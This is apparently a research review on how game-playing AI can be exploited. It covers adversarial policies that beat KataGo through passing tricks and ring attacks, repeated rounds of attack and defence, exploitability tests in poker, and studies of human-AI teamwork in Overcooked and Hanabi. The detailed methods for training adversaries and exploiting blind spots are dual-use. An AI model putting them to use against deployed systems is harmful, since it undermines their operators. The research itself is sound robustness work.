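2. They gave the adversary a small network with random weights, which encouraged it to explore instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo.
3. The adversary played against the victim, and its network learned only from the adversary's own moves. Learning from both sides' moves would have trained it partly to imitate KataGo.
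4. When the adversary searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
5. The adversary started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, usually 50% or 75% of games, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

The fourth step is the main difference from self-play. A program that learns by self-play models its opponent as choosing moves the way it would, so it avoids setting traps that it would answer correctly. An adversary with access to KataGo's network can find a trap that works only because KataGo replies badly.

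These predictions were imperfect because they showed how KataGo would reply without searching. Simulating its full search would have multiplied the adversary's computation by the number of visits, and the predictions without search were good enough.

The adversary needed grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

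### A trick with passing

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Its training used only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own.

The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones on the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed without capturing those stones, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, it lost most of its territory because of the stray stones. After KataGo's last move, its network had estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

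Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, but the rule created a new weakness. In a position called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is often best. The repaired KataGo couldn't pass, so it moved first and lost its stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the repaired program, though it lost to the original.

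### The ring attack

Another adversary, also trained against the repaired KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It places some stones where KataGo will surround them, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. An amateur would capture the stones inside the ring in time. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

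This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Two perfect players who alternated colours would each win half their games, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at a million visits and gave it a billion visits instead. It still chose a losing move in all five.

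The adversary is bad at Go. It lost to one of the researchers, a novice, and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server. The results are circular, like those of the three Pokémon agents that beat one another in turn. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone who doesn't know how to exploit it.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, or about 14% of the computing power that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

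### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to win in the same way without a computer's help. The plan has four parts:

- Build a small group that KataGo will surround.
- Surround the resulting ring.
- Make the capture certain before KataGo starts to defend.
- Hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

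Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat the programs KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 search visits per move.

Other people have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. The trained adversary adapted less well, winning only 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against another program, ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues gave it no practice against these opponents, and it was still predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine understood the general idea and could adjust the details to the program he was playing.

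### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the network has learned a way of counting liberties that fails for rings. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers.

A stone that receives a count of three liberties from the east and has one of its own can pass a count of four to the west. This works when the group is a line or has branches, because each count only travels outwards. In a ring, a count can travel all the way round and be added again. KataGo may then count twelve liberties for a ring that has six, and leave the ring undefended.

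A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play does little to correct KataGo's mistake.

The best evidence for this explanation is that editing a position to break the ring usually corrects KataGo's judgement, even if the stones inside stay surrounded. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also misjudged rings badly. He was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation. Researchers have since separately tested its two parts, the structure of the network and the rarity of rings in training.

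### Training on attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired versions of KataGo. The new adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using ring attacks. KataGo had learned to handle the old adversary's rings but not rings in general.

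Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They report that further training raised an adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. They don't state how much KataGo searched in those games, and more search can greatly lower an adversary's win rate. Against the December 2023 version, their ring adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the project, acknowledges in *Beyond the Board* that this version was harder to attack.

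A different adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented KataGo from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary against the May version. The new adversary built larger, longer rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

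This last adversary started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version, so it needed only another 293 processor-days of training, about 0.7% of the computing power used to train the KataGo version it beat. Once one adversary has succeeded, training the next can take much less computing power.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks over nine rounds, in each of which they trained a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved copy. The KataGo copy played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

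The defender usually learned to beat the latest adversary quickly, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But when the researchers trained the adversary once more after the ninth round of defence, it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used about a quarter as much computing power as the defender's.

All the adversaries from the nine rounds attacked rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. People would find these attacks about equally easy to defend against, but a defence the program learned against one didn't reliably work against the next.

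To test the defender against less familiar opponents, Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries outside the nine rounds. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The repair gave some protection, then, when the defender searched more. It also made the defender slightly worse at normal Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

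One of the two new attacks relied on leaving many stones open to immediate capture. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a commenter suggested this attack might exploit a different flaw, such as losses too many moves away for the search to find. KataGo's developer replied that it was still a ring attack.

Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 processor-days, 18 times as many as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that ways of finding varied attacks with less compute might eventually make this kind of training work, because defending against any one fixed attack is easy.

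### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

If local counting were the whole problem, a transformer might avoid it, because it can compare distant parts of the board directly within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

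Ring attacks beat this program too. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The program also misjudged a ring on a small 11-by-11 board. It gave the losing side an average 80% chance of winning, but this fell to 2% when one stone was moved to break the ring.

Convolution is therefore not the only possible cause. Self-play is the more likely common factor, because dangerous rings are so rare in it that a program can become very strong without understanding them. However, the transformer had only 16 layers and much less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

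| Program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 97% | not reported |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not reported |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer | not reported | 78% |

The adversaries differed in how much training they had and in luck, so the rows aren't a ranking of the repairs. For example, the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo became easier to exploit.

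### KataGo since 2024

The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers had just begun to release larger networks, but testing them would have required substantial changes to the attack software. Another group had combined convolution with a transformer and found the hybrid more reliable on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. KataGo has since added support for transformers.

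In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. He apparently didn't use a ring attack or anything like it. His win gives some indication of how large KataGo's lead over the best players is in normal play, but it is little evidence of whether the repairs have held. Testing that would require training new adversaries against a current version.

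### A cheaper test for poker

Poker researchers can estimate exploitability without training an adversary. In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response, a method for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It requires access to the policy of the program being tested, including how likely the program is to take each action with each possible hand.

The method keeps a list of the hands that the program might hold and updates the probability of each one whenever the program acts. If the program would raise with a pair of aces nine times as often as with a weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds of aces relative to the weak hand by nine. The method then compares folding, calling and a few bet sizes, and picks the action with the highest expected winnings. To keep the calculation simple, it assumes that neither player will bet again after this decision.

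That assumption is usually wrong, so a true best response would win more. But the method plays real hands by the normal rules, so its average winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability.

Leading programs of the time lost more than three big blinds a hand to this method, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Always folding loses 0.75 big blinds a hand on average, because the player alternates between compulsory bets of half a big blind and one big blind. Strong programs typically beat one another by a small fraction of a big blind a hand, so their match results did not show how exploitable they were.

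These programs had computed their strategies for simplified versions of poker, which treated similar hands as the same and allowed only a few bet sizes. Programs that share the same simplifications can't easily exploit one another's errors. A newer program, DeepStack, recalculated its strategy during each hand, and local best response lost money to it. DeepStack could still be exploitable, because local best response looks only one decision ahead and can miss strategies that take several decisions to work.

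The method relies on features of poker, such as a manageable number of possible hands, so it can't be transferred directly to Go. But other games show the same gap between match results and exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that agents for a digital card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against opponents trained to beat them. The researchers ran this training only once per agent, so some of the difference may be due to luck.

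### Adversaries for cooperative games

In a two-player game like Go, an adversary that tries to make its victim lose is trying to win. In a cooperative game, however, it can make its victim fail by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about the victim because no partner could do well with such a player.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small game. In a possible version of it, one player chooses A or B, and the other chooses C, D or E. Both score 1 for A with C or B with D, and 0 for A with D or B with C. If the second player chooses E, both lose a point whatever the first player does.

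An ordinary adversary in the second role always picks E, and the first player learns nothing useful. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning its strategy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. E is never a best response, but C and D are. If the first player always chooses A, a rational adversary will choose D, and the first player can improve by choosing B more often. The safest strategy is to choose A and B equally often, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

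In larger games, nobody can list all the rational strategies, so the method, called rational policy gradient, gives each adversary a practice partner called the manipulator. The adversary trains only to score well with its manipulator, so it always learns to play sensibly with at least one partner. The manipulator calculates how a small change in its own play would alter what the adversary learns next, and uses this to steer the adversary towards strategies that go badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

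Lauffer and colleagues tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals in a shared kitchen. An agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner found by the method. The agent had learned to move clockwise around the kitchen and relied on its partner doing the same. The adversary moved anticlockwise, so the two blocked each other. Either direction works if both cooks choose it, so this is a real weakness that an ordinary human partner could expose by accident.

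The researchers also used the method to train agents to be harder to exploit. They tested these agents in a simple game in which two players collect coins, score when the colours match, and cannot see each other's position. In one attack, they searched for a rational partner that made the agent's score as low as possible. In the other, they searched for a partner with which the agent did badly but another agent did well.

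| How the agent trained | Score in training | Score against the lowest-score attack | Score against the comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary chosen by comparison | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play agent looked safe against the first attack, but the second found a partner that reduced its score to 0.16. A perfect version of the first attack would have found that partner or one that reduced the score further.

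The last agent did well against both attacks, a better result than any of the Go repairs achieved. But the game is far simpler than Go, and Lauffer and colleagues didn't put the agent through repeated rounds of new adversaries. The method also offers nothing new for Go, because it reduces to ordinary adversarial training in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

### People and trained adversaries compared

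People and trained adversaries tend to find different weaknesses, partly because an adversary can play many more games. DeepMind's testers needed at most 72 games to learn how to beat the Capture the Flag agents on one map. The ring adversary trained on about a million games, which would take a person 115 years of non-stop play at an hour a game.

With few games, people depend on noticing frequent habits, such as the routes that the Capture the Flag agents took. Dangerous rings are rare in normal Go. Many enthusiasts and professionals have used KataGo since it came out in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited rings before their adversary did. Most of those people were using KataGo to study or practise, so this isn't a fair test of what a determined human search would have found. Even so, they would have had little reason to try building rings.

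| | People | Trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games | Tens to hundreds | About 90,000 for the passing trick and a million for the ring attack |
| Access | A chance to play repeatedly | A copy of the policy that can play huge numbers of games, and often its network's outputs |
| Cost | Hours or days of skilled people's time | 20 processor-days for the passing trick and 2,223 for the ring attack |
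| Understanding | Players can usually explain their plan | Somebody has to work out the plan from recorded games |
| Reuse | People can adapt the plan to other programs | The network may do badly against other programs without more training |

Adversaries can also miss weaknesses that exist. The original ring adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked at high search. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly, so a developer who stopped at round eight might have concluded that the repair had worked. But the last adversary beat the defenders from all three of those rounds.

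Developers who can't afford such training have cheaper options. Samvelyan points out that MADRID, the program that searched for bad starting positions in football, needs no training.

A developer can give adversaries unlimited access to its own policy. Outsiders often can't copy a commercial program or play it a million times, but they can train an adversary on a similar public program and then try it against the private one, as people did with FineArt. Keeping a policy secret therefore gives limited protection if other policies share its weaknesses.

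How easily people can reuse an attack depends on the attack. After studying the adversaries' games, Pelrine tried several of the newer methods himself. Tseng and colleagues describe the results:

- He beat the transformer program at 65,536 visits with a ring attack, which was the easiest of these to carry out.
- With the large rings, he beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.
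- With the earlier attack on the same version, which needs a more intricate arrangement of stones, he needed more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits.
- With the gift attack, he won at one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

The gift attack is hard for people to carry out because KataGo must rate the gift as a good move without searching far enough ahead to see the consequences. *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR.AI's collection of sample games, notes that this takes more precision the further KataGo searches. A person has to guess whether a position meets both conditions, which an adversary that can run KataGo's network can check before each move.

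The large-ring attack was stronger than the earlier one at high search and easier for a person to copy. To learn which weaknesses matter most in practice, developers could have people try each attack that an adversary finds. An attack that a person can learn from a few recorded games needs no special software to repeat and can spread quickly.

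## What do people reveal when they play as teammates?

People who play alongside an agent reveal how far it depends on partners who behave like those it trained with. Lauffer and colleagues' Overcooked agent moved clockwise round the kitchen and failed with a partner that moved the other way, but the researchers had to search for that partner. In studies with people, ordinary players have exposed the same kind of dependence just by trying to help.

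### Why agents develop private conventions

A partner's mistake can hurt an agent more than an opponent's mistake. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses an option that is worth 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly. The partner does something else, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

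Self-play also works differently in cooperative games. In a competitive game, a copy that finds a weakness wins by exploiting it, so the agents have a reason to keep changing. But two cooperating copies that have found one good way to work together have no reason to try another, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. The copies' choice may be arbitrary, like driving on the left, but both come to rely on it as a convention.

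Some of these conventions would baffle a person. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. Other agents may not interpret such signals correctly either. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired with each other.

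### Two cooks in a corridor

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a convention. Two players who meet face to face can pass each other in two ways, and either works if both choose the same one.

In an Overcooked kitchen, two cooks might meet in the middle of a corridor three squares wide. To pass, each cook moves to one side, then walks forward. Because they face each other, they end up on different sides of the corridor if both move to their own right or both to their own left.

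| | Person moves to their right | Person moves to their left |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent moves to its right** | They pass | They block each other |
| **Agent moves to its left** | They block each other | They pass |

Two agents trained together may always move to their right, so they pass each other every time. A person who always moves left blocks the agent every time, and one who picks a side at random blocks it half the time. The agent may also not have learned what to do when blocked, because its partner never blocked it in training. A more flexible agent would try the other side.

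Suppose the cooks meet 20 times in a game of 300 steps and lose three steps each time they block each other. The team loses 60 steps, a fifth of the game, if the person keeps moving left, but only six if the person gives in after two collisions and moves right from then on. The agent is equally rigid in both games, but its rigidity hardly affects the team's score in the second.

### People in the kitchen

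Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked to study this problem. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup. The five standard kitchens present different challenges. Coordination Ring is a loop in which cooks who walk in opposite directions collide. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, so neither can make soup alone.

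The researchers trained one agent by self-play and another in a population. They also recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and trained a third agent to work with that network. They then recruited 60 people online. Each person played with only one type of agent, in all five kitchens.

The agent trained with the human imitation scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually relied on movement in one direction at each stage of the task. They often collided with people and kept doing so until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots. It sometimes waited for a person to collect the soup from that pot while the person was filling the other.

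Two years later, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to train a better partner without recording human play. In their method, fictitious co-play, 32 agents first learn separately by self-play, so they are likely to develop different conventions. The researchers keep an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent. A new agent then learns to work with all 96. Because these partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

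Training with unskilled partners helped the new agent a lot. Its team delivered an average of 10.6 soups a game when its teammate was a network that imitated people. This fell to 4.7 when the researchers left the untrained and half-trained partners out of the agent's training.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from different training methods, in random order. They earned ten cents for each soup and an average bonus of $6.74, or about 3.4 soups a game across all partners. Teams scored significantly higher when the agent was trained by fictitious co-play than when it was trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitated human play.

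People also preferred this agent, although its lead over the agent trained with an imitation of human players was only just statistically significant. It used one pot about 55% of the time, close to the 57% for people, while the other agents relied heavily on a single pot. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant stepped aside.

### When people dislike a partner that scores well

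In Hanabi, people's opinions of a partner can differ sharply from the team's results. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021) compared SmartBot, a rule-based program, with an agent trained by Other-Play, a method that is meant to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by discouraging arbitrary conventions. Each participant played a series of games with each agent without knowing which was which.

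The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but people preferred SmartBot on almost every question. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked, reports that participants found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well. People get little use from a partner's hints if they can't work out what the hints mean.

A larger study with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), found that several measures predicted people's preferences among AI teammates better than the team's score did, including the variety of an agent's actions and how well it worked with other AI agents.

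Comparing two kinds of agent, as both studies do, doesn't show how either kind compares with a human partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 points out of 25 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, and 15 for people with the best rule-based agents. These figures come from different players, and according to *The Hanabi Challenge*, people online often abandon games once a perfect score is out of reach. It is fairer to have the same people play with every kind of partner, as in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), where 94 people each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

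### OpenAI Five as a teammate

The largest set of cooperative games comes from OpenAI Five's public Arena, where people could play with the bots or against them. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. It quotes OpenAI's win and loss figures for the competitive games, but only a count for the cooperative ones.

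OpenAI says that its testers felt supported by the bots. Sheever, a Dota 2 presenter, said a bot had sacrificed its hero for her, and joked that it must have wrongly assumed she knew what she was doing. That may be close to the truth, because the bots had trained with copies of themselves, which usually played well, so backing up a teammate was probably a good habit in training. With a weaker teammate, the same habit could lead a bot into a losing fight.

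The number of games shows that people were keen to play with the bots, but not how well people and bots worked together. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to compare mixed teams with similar teams of people and ask players to rate both kinds of teammate. Even a high win rate could mean only that the bots were good at Dota 2. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to the good results of mixed teams in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag.

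### New people in new kitchens

The Overcooked agents described so far worked with people in kitchens the agents had trained in. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent on arbitrary layouts might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Jha and colleagues tested this idea with cross-environment cooperation, which trains an agent only with copies of itself but keeps changing the kitchen.

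The first test was a small game in which a red agent and a blue agent score when they stand on different green squares. One self-play pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. If red from one pair plays with blue from the other, both go to the same square. Fictitious co-play taught an agent to take the free square, but the agent failed when the squares moved.

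The cross-environment agent worked well with unfamiliar partners even on an arrangement it hadn't seen in training. It scored 0.931, where 1 would mean scoring on every step. Even an ideal partner would score only 0.955, because it needs three steps to reach its square. A rule like "red goes up" doesn't help when the squares can be anywhere, so the agents probably had to learn rules that also worked with other partners.

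A program could generate about 10^17 Overcooked kitchens by taking the walls from one of the five standard kitchens, moving the pots, onions, plates and serving points, and sometimes rotating the result. The researchers kept the five original arrangements and 100 generated ones out of training. In those 100 kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero with unfamiliar AI partners, while the cross-environment agents cooked and served soup.

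Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two standard kitchens. The cross-environment agent scored higher with people than the fictitious co-play agent did, even though it had not trained in the test kitchen and the fictitious co-play agent had. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in that kitchen. E3T had trained with a partly random partner and learned to predict its partner's actions.

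People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T. It also collided with them less often than any other agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gave way to people and went along with their plans, even when those plans were poor. However, an agent can also avoid collisions by standing aside and doing little, so the collision count is only useful alongside the score.

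People also played with single-kitchen agents in a kitchen those agents had never seen. These teams did badly, and people found the agents the most frustrating of all. Training on many kitchens therefore helped agents cope with new people and new kitchens at the same time.

Some of this benefit may have little to do with conventions. An agent that trains in one kitchen with one partner sees few situations, so a new partner can easily lead it into one it hasn't seen. *OvercookedV2* (2025) concludes that this limited experience explains much of the trouble agents have with new partners in Overcooked, and introduces a version of the game that depends more on coordination. Training in varied kitchens would help an agent handle unfamiliar situations even if it didn't learn to respond more to its partner.

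### Kitchens with different walls

The new kitchens in Jha and colleagues' tests had walls that the agents had already seen in training. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that this made the kitchens too easy. In their benchmark, agents train on generated kitchens that aren't based on the test kitchens.

Most of their agents scored close to zero in the five standard kitchens, even when paired with copies of themselves. The best averaged 13 points a game, less than one soup is worth, while an agent trained in those kitchens averaged 217. No people took part, but the best agent also did poorly with unfamiliar AI partners and was often only slightly better than one that acted at random.

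Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in 32 kitchens, including squeezed, rotated and mirrored versions of a simple layout. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 games. They had apparently learned little in training about kitchens with different walls.

The benchmark leaves open whether varied training can work in entirely new kitchens, because better training kitchens and longer training might have improved the results. About a quarter of its randomly generated training kitchens were impossible to solve, and many others required long, inefficient routes. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained their own agents for about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for the cross-environment agents.

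### Varying the kitchen and the partner

Training agents in different kitchens can't remove a convention that works in every kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. One pair could always meet at the goal furthest to the left, wherever the goals were, while another pair always met at the one furthest to the right. Both rules work on every map, so more training on new maps won't remove either of them, but an agent from one pair can't work with an agent from the other.

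In this game, cross-environment agents handled new goal locations well but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent trained on varied partners and maps.

Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety by making the training partner partly random. That agent scored 28 with unfamiliar AI partners in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for the ordinary cross-environment agent. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with a method closer to fictitious co-play. They trained six agents separately on varied kitchens, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's next action, and it did worse when this task was removed.

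Seventy-three people each played one game with the new agent and one with each of five others, in one of two standard kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including fictitious co-play and the cross-environment agent. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. But the comparison left out E3T, which had scored higher with people than the cross-environment agent did in the earlier study. The kitchens also came from the same generator, so the new agent may still fail in kitchens with different walls.

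Training on many layouts helped agents work with new people and in new arrangements of familiar kitchens, and training with varied partners helped further. There is little evidence that either helps people and agents work together in a kitchen with an entirely new structure.

Another approach is to have a coding agent write the policy as a program, which *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tries in Hanabi and in new OvercookedV2 kitchens. People can read the program and look for hidden conventions before they play.

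### When a partner can exploit the agent

Even a serious flaw in an agent teammate gives a person no advantage, because a coordination failure hurts both players. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato soup and collects only tomatoes, but a fictitious co-play agent keeps adding onions, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

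An agent's habit is exploitable when somebody can benefit from it at the agent's or the team's expense. This can't happen in Overcooked if both players care only about the shared score. But people may also want to avoid effort, in which case they can take advantage of an agent that always makes up for an idle partner.

Suppose a team makes ten soups if both players work and eight if the agent works alone. If the person would give up three soups to avoid the effort of helping, working is worth 10 − 3 = 7 soups to them and doing nothing is worth 8. They will leave the work to the agent, and the team will make two fewer soups.

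Strouse and colleagues' results suggest that an agent could be vulnerable to this. The fictitious co-play agent and an untrained partner that acted at random still delivered 8.6 soups a game, compared with 10.6 when the agent's partner was the human imitation. Training with useless partners had taught the agent to do most of the work itself, which helps a beginner but also lets a partner be lazy. The human participants moved much less than the agents, but they had little reason to be lazy because they earned money for every soup, and beginners trying their best might also move less.

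An agent could discourage laziness by doing less when its partner does nothing. It would then need to tell a lazy partner from a slow one, or it would withhold help from beginners who need it.

Agents can also leave the work to people. Carroll and colleagues found that, in one position in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, the agent trained with an imitation of a human left most of the hard work to the imitation.

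A convention can also become a weakness when the team has opponents. If two agents always pass each other on the right, an opponent who notices can wait there. Even a partner may act somewhat like an opponent if its interests differ. In some Melting Pot games, agents accustomed to cooperative partners couldn't protect themselves against selfish ones.

### How much of the adapting do people do?

People adapt to their partners, so a team may score well even when the agent doesn't adapt. Carroll and colleagues saw this in a small kitchen called Cramped Room, where self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving point even when a person was in the way. People learned to keep that route clear. The researchers suspect this is why the self-play agents did better with real people than expected from their results with a model that imitated people.

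The simplest way to limit this effect is to give people little time to learn. In Strouse and colleagues' study, each person played four games in each kitchen, each with a different type of agent. They couldn't practise with the same type of agent in the same kitchen, although they could recognise its habits from another kitchen. Zhang and colleagues gave each person only one game with each type of agent. They also randomised the order, so that no agent benefited from always coming last, when people knew the game better.

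Carroll and colleagues paired each person with the same type of agent in all five kitchens, so people had more time to adapt to it. This is closer to how people would use an agent they worked with every day, but it makes the score a weaker test of whether the agent can adapt to them.

Researchers can also use partners that don't learn, such as networks that imitate people. If a team with a fixed partner does well, its success can't come from a person making up for the agent's faults. But these networks can be poor substitutes for people. Carroll and colleagues' networks sometimes kept walking into each other, so the researchers programmed them to make a random move when stuck.

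A high score might also mean that one player did nearly everything. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a study with 25 people, therefore compared its teams with a person playing alone and with a person who had an expert human partner. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) chose kitchens in which players can't score highly by working independently, so an agent can't succeed by doing everything itself. People can still learn to fit in with a rigid partner, though.

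The clearest evidence that an agent adapts comes from comparing its behaviour in the same situation with different partners. Zhang and colleagues paired an agent with AI partners from early, middle and late stages of training. In one situation, the agent was holding an onion, one pot already contained two onions, and a nearer pot contained one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually used the nearer pot, where the partner was likely to add the last onion. With an unskilled partner, it more often walked to the other pot and completed the soup itself. The partners were frozen, so the agent must have been adapting to them.

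## How should such a test be run and its result read?

Studies of agents as teammates usually give people little time with each agent, so that a good score reflects the agent's ability to adapt. Testers looking for exploitable habits instead need enough time to learn how the agent plays, a reason to try ideas that may lose, and a policy that stays the same while they try them. The most informative result is how often the best team wins once it has settled on a plan, because an average over all games also includes the losses of people who were still searching.

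### Keeping the policy fixed

Changing the agent during a test makes the results hard to interpret. If testers win 10% of games in both the first and second weeks, they may have learned nothing, or they may have found a weakness that the developer then removed.

Even with its weights frozen, an agent built on a language model can keep written notes from one game to the next, and the notes may change its play as much as new weights would. The organisers should either delete the notes after each game or treat the agent as one that is still learning.

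Some agents will keep learning after their release, so testing a frozen copy covers only part of the problem. Testers could find a weakness in a frozen copy, let the developer repair it, and start again on the new version. They would then compare how many hours they needed to find a weakness in each version and how long each repair took. Pooling wins from before and after a repair would hide both.

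### Who plays, and what they earn

Finding a weakness and exploiting it can take different skills. GamesBeat reports that 115 people beat OpenAI Five in the Arena's competitive games, and that 63% of them held Immortal, Dota 2's top rank. Ordinary players could rarely win, even though anyone could suggest a plan. But visitors found tricks that beat OpenAI's earlier bot and that one of the best specialists in the world had missed. A good team might therefore combine people practised at finding exploits in games with people who can carry out a difficult plan.

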